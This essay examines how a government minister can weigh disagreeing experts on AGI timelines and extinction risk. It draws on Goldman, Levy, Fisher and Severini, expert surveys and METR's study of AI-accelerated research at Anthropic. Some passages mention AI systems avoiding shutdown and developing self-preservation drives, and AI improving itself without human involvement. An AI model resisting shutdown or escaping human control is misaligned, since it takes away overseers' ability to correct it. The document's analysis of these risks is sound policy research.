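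*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some idea of how arguments about AI affect people with different amounts of knowledge. In March 2026 Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, presented his case at Harvard, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Nine of the 15 matched participants who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers also gained the most confidence. Ten experts are too few to show much, the audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a persuasive skeptic. Still, a minister convinced by an hour with one expert should wonder whether another expert would have convinced her equally.

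The third kind of evidence includes formal credentials. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement among experts, because the people who award a degree confirm that the student has mastered what they consider the basic methods and facts. Like Geoffrey Hinton's prizes, a doctorate in machine learning is better evidence of technical skill than of good judgment about AI in 2040. Credentials help a minister exclude people who know nothing about AI, but they don't help her choose between Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award and disagree about where present AI systems are heading.

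Interests are easier to check, since anyone can find out whether an expert owns shares in an AI company or works for an organization that raises money by warning about AI. If only one of two experts has such an interest and the minister has no other evidence, Goldman thinks she is justified in trusting the other expert more. In AI, however, both experts often have such an interest. Goldman also warns of biases that affect a whole field, which an outsider may never notice because all the experts she could ask share them.

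Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. For AI, though, they are informative mainly about the near future, and which forecasters look best depends on the period examined. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first calculated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario.

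### When agreement is evidence

The last of the five kinds of evidence, agreement among other experts, is the easiest for a government to collect, because a minister can count signatures or commission a survey. Goldman objects to relying on the count because a guru's thousand devoted followers would have agreed with him whatever he said, so they make him no more credible than he would be alone.

The difference can be very large. Suppose that a minister starts with no idea whether a claim about AI is true, so she gives it a 50% chance. Each of five experts has a 70% chance of being right about such claims, whether the claim is true or false, and they make their mistakes independently. All five say it is true. Each expert multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so by Bayes' rule the odds become

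(0.7/0.3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1,

which is a probability of about 98.6%. Now suppose that only one of them has examined the question and the other four repeat whatever she says. The minister hears the same five answers, but the probability is only 70%.

A majority can have the weaker evidence. If one expert and two of that expert's followers say a claim is true, while two experts who worked separately say it is false, the vote is three to two in favor. But the followers add no evidence, so the count is one expert against two, and the probability that the claim is true is 30%. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

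According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement counts as evidence if she is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong, even if the two do not work in complete isolation. Suppose the first expert's view has a 70% chance of being true, and a critical colleague would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Her agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and raises the probability to about 78%. Four such colleagues, if each checks the work separately, would raise it from 70% to about 92%. Scientists who read and test one another's work are in this position, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of experts working in isolation, but much stronger evidence than agreement among a guru's followers.

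Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that a follower's agreement never adds any evidence, and gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. One reason to doubt the principle is that people choose whom to follow. Suppose four people who know something about AI separately compare several rival experts and choose the same one. Even if they then repeat everything she says, their choice is evidence that she is reliable. A minister who knew nothing else about the expert would have a reason to trust her more, but should count that reason only once, not again each time the four endorse another of her claims.

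Coady also sees some truth in Goldman's principle, and explains it with economists' work on information cascades, in which sensible people can reach an impressive consensus that rests on little evidence. Suppose people announce their views in turn, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may end up agreeing, but a listener has learned only what the first two knew, which makes the claim about 84% likely.

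AI systems are an extreme example of agreement without independence. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Because the models are not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent respondents would be.

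The 241 models' answers probably reflect shared sources. Developers train models on much of the same text, including published surveys of AI researchers, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters. Models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that human experts have never reached. An official who gets the same answer from three chatbots has learned little more than she would have from one.

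More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as copying. Kauk thinks models might be starting to base their answers on their own abilities, but nothing in the study shows this.

Human experts give answers from 0% to 70%, so they are plainly not all copying one leader. But agreement within a particular group may be less independent. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) observes that many people in AI safety and the communities around it have come to share the view that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that it will then transform the world. He thinks outsiders should take these views seriously. However, a minister who hears them from ten members of the same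 community should not treat them as ten independent findings.

Experts can also depend on the same evidence without copying one another. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects reactions to METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made alarming new predictions. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. If each of them checked METR's reasoning, their agreement makes it less likely that METR made an obvious mistake. But if there is a one-in-five chance of an error that none of them could detect, such as misleading data from inside the company, that chance remains one in five however many people agree.

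The AI Futures Project's own estimates also support one another less than they would if they came from separate companies and separate data. Its forecasters used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and most of the results fell in 2027, with one in mid-2028. One method extends a trend in how much Anthropic says it has automated, another extends staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them, and a third adjusts the group's earlier model to fit METR's estimate.

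Survey organizers sometimes deliberately let experts influence one another's answers. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This lets experts correct misunderstandings of a question and learn from good arguments they overlooked. The final answers may well be better than the original ones, but policymakers should not treat them as 272 independent judgments. Organizers can keep the benefits of both independence and discussion by publishing the answers from before and after the discussion.

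### Levy's case for abandoning the problem

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed," since novices can sometimes find good evidence about experts but often cannot. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He agrees that people look at Goldman's five sources and are right to, but he argues that novices cannot use them well enough to settle a dispute between apparent experts, because that takes the expertise they lack.

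Levy expects skilled debaters to outshine experts in front of a lay audience, whether or not the debaters are right. It is even harder for lay people to judge whether experts reached their views independently. Scientists have to depend on one another, and a biologist who accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust is doing nothing wrong. People who reject climate science accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and only someone who knows the field well can tell groupthink from healthy reliance on colleagues. Members of the community that Williams describes may likewise agree because the arguments are good or because they read the same blogs and go to the same parties, and a minister would need to know the arguments to tell which.

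Levy compares a novice who tries to settle such a dispute to an expert who makes confident pronouncements outside her own field. He thinks Goldman's criteria can only extend trust that people already have. A minister who trusts METR will tend to trust forecasters who rely on its data, while one who trusts LeCun will tend to trust those who share his doubts about present systems. Each will think she has applied the criteria carefully, but they will lead her to the right experts only if she began by trusting the right people. Levy therefore thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem and work on helping people to trust better.

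Levy's argument is strongest against a minister who wants to decide on her own whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right, and weaker against more modest uses of the criteria. She needs no technical knowledge to see that a forecast for last year was wrong, or that an expert works for an AI company. Her staff can also ask experts from different camps what they relied on, which will often reveal that several forecasts share a source. Levy's examples also come mostly from fields with an established consensus, such as climate science, where trusting the mainstream is a sensible default. Experts have no such consensus about when AGI will arrive, so even a minister who trusts the right experts has no single view to adopt.

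### Suspending judgment or adopting the spread

A minister who cannot justify siding with some experts over others can suspend judgment about whether AGI will arrive by 2040. This is honest and keeps her from being swayed by whichever expert she met last, but she still has to set a budget.

She can instead defer to the experts as a group and adopt the whole spread of their forecasts. The simplest way is to average the probabilities they give to each outcome. Grace and colleagues did this with dates by turning each researcher's answers into a curve showing the probability of a milestone by each year, then averaging the curves. A minister who gave equal weight to Kokotajlo's view (again taken as 60%) and Erdil's 20% would put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at 40%.

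A policymaker should keep the individual forecasts as well as the average. If half the experts say 5% and half say 95%, the average is 50%, the same as if all of them said 50%. But when experts are divided this way, someone may soon discover which half is right, and her probability would then move close to 5% or 95%. She therefore has much more reason to pay for research into the dispute and to avoid irreversible commitments.

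A policymaker's decision can also depend on which average she uses. Suppose a precaution is justified only if the risk of extinction or disempowerment is above 10%. Based on the 2023 survey, she would reject it using the median of 5% and accept it using the mean of 16.2%. If she regards each researcher as equally likely to be right, she should use the mean, because it takes account of the minority who think the danger is very high. But a few careless or extreme answers can raise the mean a lot. She should ask for both figures, and how far the mean would fall without the highest answers.

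Averaging experts' forecasts reduces the error caused by dependence between them, but doesn't eliminate it. If five experts all say 70%, the average is 70%, whether or not four of them are copying the fifth. A non-expert who uses the average won't reach the 98.6% she would get by starting from even odds and treating each forecast as independent evidence. If the five really did have separate evidence, she will be too cautious. Averaging also still gives extra weight to an expert whom others follow. If an expert and three followers say 60% and one independent expert says 10%, the average is 50%, but it would be 35% if she counted the followers and their leader as one.

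The average also depends on which researchers the organizers ask. In 2023, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. A survey that reached more of them would have produced an earlier average date even if no one had changed their mind.

A minister can both suspend judgment and adopt the spread. She can decline to believe that AGI will arrive in any particular decade and still give it about a 20% chance by 2039, as the panel's answers from spring 2026 imply. That probability is high enough to matter when a government plans power stations and pensions, but not high enough for it to assume that AGI will have arrived. The panel answered before METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, so she should ask for new answers before relying on the old ones.

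## Beliefs about history and technology behind the forecasts

A minister who averages the experts' forecasts still doesn't know why they differ. Fisher and Severini think it would not help her much to find out which experts know the most about AI. They argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different beliefs about how history unfolds and how technology changes. A computer scientist has no special authority on those subjects.

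They accept, however, that the public has reason to defer to experts on technical questions, such as whether developers will run short of resources or whether larger systems will stop improving. They also set aside whether AI will do good or harm, because that question matters much less if AI has little effect. On that question, they report that Geoffrey Hinton thinks temperament rather than technical disagreement separates optimists about AI from pessimists, and that he attributes his own worry about human extinction to being "mildly depressed."

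### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini use "transformationalists" for people who expect AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" for people who doubt that it will or that anyone can know it will. Both views have strong and weak versions.

Strong transformationalists think a radical transformation is inevitable. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, reached this view by studying the rapid improvement of computer chips. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a limit. But he thinks a new technology always takes over with a steeper curve, so overall progress stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in what he calls the Singularity. Nick Bostrom, a weak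 transformationalist, thinks a radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible, but that no one can guarantee either condition.

Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but expect less from technology. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that everything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for endless growth. Strong skeptics such as Margaret Boden doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead, but they don't predict that AI will disappoint. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who has similar doubts, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

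Data alone often cannot settle a dispute like the one between Kurzweil and Modis. Suppose some measure of technology starts at 1 and doubles every year. Without a limit, it reaches 32 after five years. If it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches about 31, which is too close to 32 to distinguish reliably with imperfect measurements. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 506, and after 15 years they are 32,768 and 970. A forecaster who has to choose between the curves in year five needs some reason beyond the data to expect a ceiling.

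### Three questions behind every forecast

Fisher and Severini think that anyone who forecasts AI's long-run effects has to assume answers to three questions that science cannot settle.

Forecasts about AI depend partly on beliefs about whether people can build a non-biological intelligence and whether they would recognize it. The philosopher John Searle has argued that intelligence depends on biology. People who disagree with him still need to decide what would count as evidence of intelligence, since computers outdid humans at arithmetic long before anyone thought them intelligent. Fisher and Severini suspect that real intelligence includes the ability to recognize what is relevant in a situation without an endless list of rules, and that AI may lack this ability.

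This question matters less to a minister than to philosophers, because the main surveys define their milestones by what AI can do and what it costs. Searle could be right and AI could still replace most accountants. The more important question for her is whether AI can surpass people at work that has no clear right answer. Acemoglu argues that on such tasks AI learns mostly from how people behave, and so will not do better than they do. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't refute him, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. METR's November tests included a few tasks of the kind he means. In one, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

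Forecasters also have to decide how much of the past to use as evidence and how far ahead to predict. Someone who looks at all of human history may see progress speeding up again and again, while someone who looks at the past few decades will see productivity growth slowing in most industrialized countries. Both are right about the facts, and knowing about AI won't help them decide which period is the better guide. Few academic historians work on the scale that Kurzweil does. Fisher and Severini think that people who work on that scale have developed their own methods and vocabulary, partly because mainstream scholars ignored them.

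The remaining question is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, the obstacles in one field that hold up progress in others. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds:

- In stagnation, bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, and each advance takes more time and effort than the last.
- In a steady state, innovations keep pace with bottlenecks.
- In a singularity, innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, and each advance makes the next one easier.

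Some economists estimate that research productivity, meaning how much progress a given amount of research yields, halves about every 13 years. Society can still keep progress steady by doubling its research effort every 13 years, which requires growth of about 5.5% a year. Progress slows if research effort grows more slowly than that and speeds up if it grows faster, so the pace of future progress depends heavily on how much research AI can do.

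### Assumptions inside survey results

Fisher and Severini argue that an official who relies on a survey only hides these questions and does not avoid them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's style of argument and cited surveys in which experts expected human-level AI by about mid-century. Fisher and Severini think those experts had probably absorbed the same beliefs about accelerating progress as Kurzweil, so the surveys made those beliefs look scientific. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run.

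They are right to criticize that sample, and AI Impacts has since used a much broader one. But they present no direct evidence of what the respondents believed about history. They also quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that the "vast majority" of his colleagues were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that such thinking was pervasive in the field when Bostrom was writing.

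A more modest version of their criticism is correct. Suppose one researcher answers "2047" because she extended a trend in computing power, and another gives the same answer because he thinks AI will develop about as fast as genetics did. A minister who learns that chip production is about to stall should discount the first forecast much more than the second, but the minister can't do that with only a median date.

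### Why long discussion changes few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI could persuade one another. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The organizers asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' arguments did not account for all of this small drop, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk.

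Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain most of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators at the organization now called METR would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. The forecasts of a typical worried participant and a typical skeptic were 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to narrow the gap only to about 21.5 points.

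The two groups disagreed more about the distant future, including how soon AI would far surpass people and how well society would respond to the danger. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the median forecasts were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group. Many skeptics evidently thought AI was dangerous but expected the danger to develop slowly.

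The skeptics also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. This is good evidence for Fisher and Severini's view that beliefs about history affect forecasts. But the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and found the worried ones through its funder and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, so we can't infer from the experiment how much such beliefs divide AI experts in general.

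Differences in knowledge may matter too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, while the most concerned knew slightly less about machine learning. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

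People read more about what already worries them, so worried experts may have been concerned before they did the reading, and skeptics might not change their minds if they read more. Only 10% of those Field invited replied, and only about ten were safety researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the group's median forecast barely moved, which also suggests that reading is not enough. Still, a minister can reasonably ask whether an expert who dismisses a danger knows the argument that it is real.

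### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative to forecasts of imminent superintelligence is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticized the use of extinction probabilities in policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

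They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods, turning those methods into products, and getting people and organizations to adopt the products. Each takes time, and they expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. They think people will remain in control of AI and that supervising it will become a growing part of many jobs. They reject the idea of a "fast takeoff," in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable.

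Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into either of Fisher and Severini's camps. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a major machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and said that he and Kapoor were not AI skeptics. They doubt that the change will come quickly or that people will lose control. A minister will therefore learn more by asking an expert what limits the speed of change than by asking whether AI will be transformative.

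*ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, argues that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects are gradual to the claim that AI is similar to earlier technologies. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, makes the related point that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Historical comparisons are least reliable for AI's possible ability to improve itself, which has no precedent.

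Narayanan now makes an explicit exception for this. In the 2026 keynote he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan gave some of his reasons in September 2026, after Anthropic published data on how much of its research AI was doing. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. He expects something similar in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the hard-to-specify work in between. He expects people to slow the process down, and he welcomes this because it keeps them in control. He thinks it would be better to regulate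 fully closed loops, in which AI does research without people, than to limit computing power.

The exception makes this worldview more useful to a minister, because she knows what would overturn it. Otherwise the worldview can be hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society, not any particular effect, and that many readers find it almost a tautology. If AI does begin to improve itself without people, the minister will need another way to think about its effects, and there may not be one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely results.

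### What researchers can now measure

The idea of self-improving AI goes back at least to 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, who reasoned that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion." For decades people could debate this only in the abstract, but METR's recent study of Anthropic quantified an early part of the process.

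*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which METR's researchers examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain why progress has roughly doubled in speed. They tentatively estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

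In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster AI methods must be improving if overall AI progress has doubled in speed. Progress comes from using more computing power and from finding better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total has doubled to four and computing power still contributes one unit, better methods must now contribute three. Methods would then be improving three times as fast as before, though with other assumptions the figure could be nearer two.

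Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labor. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that, with computing power for experiments unchanged, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor. To go two to three times as fast, Anthropic would then need the equivalent of

2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times as much labor.

She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first and the faster pace has been using them up. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This is weak confirmation, because programmers in METR's earlier trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

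Her calculation makes Fisher and Severini's question about bottlenecks more precise. A single tenfold gain in labor would not sustain the faster pace, because each new improvement takes more work than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing. Progress in AI research will accelerate if that contribution grows faster than the work gets harder, and slow down again if it grows more slowly. Researchers can track this from year to year, unlike Kurzweil's law of the universe.

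The measurements can still be interpreted in different ways. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but allows that bottlenecks might still appear. METR's study also covers one company's progress, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Bottlenecks could persist in fields such as medicine or construction even if AI research escapes its own.

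In a small pilot survey from 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. A test showing that AI had done this could therefore remove most of the disagreement between the two groups.

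The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what faster progress would do to society. The organizers asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress was ten times as fast. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such extremes. With so few participants, the exact figures mean little, but the results suggest that better tests of AI will help policymakers more with forecasts of capabilities than with forecasts of social change.

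### Whether these beliefs undermine deference

Policymakers may still be justified in deferring to experts even if their long-range forecasts depend on beliefs about history, because everyone who plans for the future relies on such beliefs. A minister who ignores the experts and budgets for an economy much like today's is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that little will change. She needs to ask whether the experts' assumptions are better than hers.

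AI experts might be better placed than policymakers to judge these beliefs. Someone who has worked on AI's future for years has at least met the main objections, and the participants in the 2023 experiment could explain views they rejected, which few ministers could do. But there is little evidence that knowing the arguments makes long-range forecasts more accurate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. Experts' knowledge of the arguments also doesn't help a minister choose between experts who know them equally well and still disagree.

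Fisher and Severini add that transformationalists have more to prove. They say that believing AGI is near requires believing that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that historical patterns persist over the long run, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. These assumptions are uncertain, and all three are less likely to be true together than any one of them alone. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be about 34%.

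But a forecaster can expect AGI without assuming endless exponential growth. Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI matches humans when the measure reaches 100. The exponential curve reaches 100 after 6.6 years and the S-curve after 6.8, so Kurzweil and Modis could disagree about the shape of progress and still roughly agree about the date. Many current forecasts also rely on a few years of data about AI rather than on patterns going back to the Big Bang. The AI Futures Project also has to assume that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at other work, and whether it will is partly a technical question. Fisher and Severini's criticism therefore applies much better to Kurzweil than to most of the forecasters governments now hear from.

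They are more convincing when they warn against treating AGI as inevitable. Companies and governments that think someone will build it whatever they do have a strong reason to try to build it first, so deferring to a forecast of AGI may help make it come true. A minister can accept that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 while recognizing that this probability depends partly on what governments decide.

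### Adding historians, philosophers and political theorists

Fisher and Severini recommend that governments consult a wider range of experts, including political theorists, epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge), and philosophers of history, science and technology. They admit that these fields have often dismissed questions about technology's long-run course, leaving them to people in the technology industry.

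The record gives no reason to think that scholars in these fields would forecast better. In the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and concluded that human thought was accelerating in the same way. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity." Modis erred in the other direction by expecting limits. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and estimated that it would level off at around 72% of the population, but US use has since passed 90%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, had earlier collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over roughly two decades. On the whole, their forecasts were less accurate than simple extrapolation.

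Historians and philosophers can contribute more by examining other people's forecasts than by making their own. A historian can tell a minister how long factories took to reorganize around electricity, and whether they waited for better motors or for managers who knew how to use them. A philosopher can point out when someone defines AGI by its capabilities and then draws conclusions about its goals. A political theorist can ask who would have the power to slow a change that engineers call unstoppable.

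Historians' expertise has limits too. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. That is useful to a labor minister planning for the next few years. But people could adopt chatbots in an ordinary way while AI automates research inside a few laboratories, and a historian could not tell from the spread of earlier technologies whether this was happening.

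A minister would gain more by having these scholars question the forecasters in front of her than by just adding the scholars to her list of advisers, which would give her more conflicting opinions and no better way to choose among them. The scholars could ask each forecaster which past change AI most resembles, where the comparison fails, and what result in the next two years would count against the forecast.

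## Financial and professional interests behind expert opinion

An expert's forecast may also depend on what the expert stands to gain. A laboratory head who tells a minister that AI will soon transform society usually owns part of a company that is worth more if people believe it. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls this kind of situation a strategic expertise context. It has four conditions:

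- One party knows much less than the other, and both of them know this.
- The gap exists because one of them is an expert and the other is not.
- The expert's interests differ to some extent from the listener's.
- The difference gives the listener at least some reason not to trust the expert completely.

Patients are in this position with doctors, and car owners with mechanics. The expert may not be lying, but the listener has to take seriously the possibility that they are.

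AI advice to governments often meets all four conditions. Officials openly admit that they know less than the companies, and the companies want customers, investment and rules they can accept. University researchers may want grants, and one of Guerrero's examples is a scientist who hopes the listener will fund her. The fourth condition varies most. An engineer may have little reason to mislead an official when she explains how her company trains its models, but she has more reason when she predicts how many businesses will buy them.

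### Why ordinary trust is not enough

Philosophers who write about testimony usually start from simple cases, such as a stranger giving directions. Many think we may believe what people tell us unless we have a special reason for doubt. Guerrero argues that in a strategic expertise context, the listener has such a reason from the start.

Many philosophers also think testimony passes on knowledge, so that if you know something and tell me, I know it too. But on a common view, I know something only if I could not easily have been wrong about it. A minister who believes an honest expert might just as easily have believed a misleading one, because she can't tell them apart. Guerrero concludes that even when her belief is true, she is partly lucky.

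He also doubts non-reductionism, the view that testimony, like eyesight, can justify belief without support from other evidence. He compares testimony in these contexts to perception in a fun house full of mirrors, where people have to learn about their surroundings before they can trust what they see.

Raz's argument for preemption relies on how often experts' beliefs are correct, but a minister only hears what they say. If a panel judges 80 of 100 questions correctly but misreports ten of those 80 answers, she will get 70 right by following it, compared with 60 on her own. Deferring can therefore still be better despite some dishonesty, but she needs some idea of how much there is.

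### How much an interest should count

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will soon transform society. An expert with shares in an AI company tells her that it will. The minister thinks this expert would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.6 even if it were false. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

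A disinterested expert might make the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The same claim from this expert would raise the minister's probability to 63%. The table adds two more speakers and shows what happens if each of them says the opposite.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Minister's probability after "it will" | After "it won't" |
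|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with an interest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% | 10% |
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% | 10% |
| Disinterested person who knows little | 0.55 | 0.45 | 34% | 26% |
| Paid spokesperson who would say it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |

When an expert has a financial or professional interest in a claim, her word is weaker evidence for it, but it still counts slightly in the claim's favor. It would count against the claim only if she were more likely to say it when it was false than when it was true, and few people are like that. Even a paid spokesperson, who would say it either way, gives a minister no reason to believe the opposite. A minister is therefore mistaken if she concludes that AI won't transform society because the people who say it will are selling AI.

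An expert with a financial or professional interest can also be more useful than an impartial person who knows little. Her interest weakens her testimony only when it would lead her to say what she says. If she says that AI won't soon transform society, the minister should lower his or her own estimate of the probability that it will to 10%, as for the disinterested expert.

These probabilities are invented, and a minister can't look up the real ones. The difficult part is estimating how likely an expert would be to make the same claim if it were false, which depends on the kind of interest she has and how strongly it affects her.

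### Gains from high expectations

Investors pay for the profits they expect, so an AI company gains as soon as people expect its technology to be powerful. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% change is worth $15 billion. Many employees also own stock, so the financial interest extends well beyond the people who run the company.

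It is harder to show that this interest changes forecasts. Surveys and interviews suggest that laboratory heads expect faster progress than the typical expert, and that researchers at leading laboratories take explosive growth more seriously than academics do. Financial interest could explain both findings. But insiders may also expect faster progress because they have seen more, or may have joined the laboratories because they already expected it.

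Some evidence suggests that financial and professional interests have only a modest effect on expert opinion. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, industry staff differed only slightly from other experts, and company leaders' forecasts over one 18-month period were only a little too optimistic. Panelists earn more for accurate answers, but a chief executive speaking to investors has different incentives. A minister should therefore probably discount company leaders' public statements more than forecasts their employees make on such a panel.

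### Gains from alarm

Companies might also gain by frightening people about AI. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen divided those who warn about it into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists." Fisher and Severini report that he described the opportunists as "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected." He argued that costly rules would protect a government-approved cartel from startups and from developers who release their models openly. Andreessen invests in technology startups, so he also has a financial interest in this argument.

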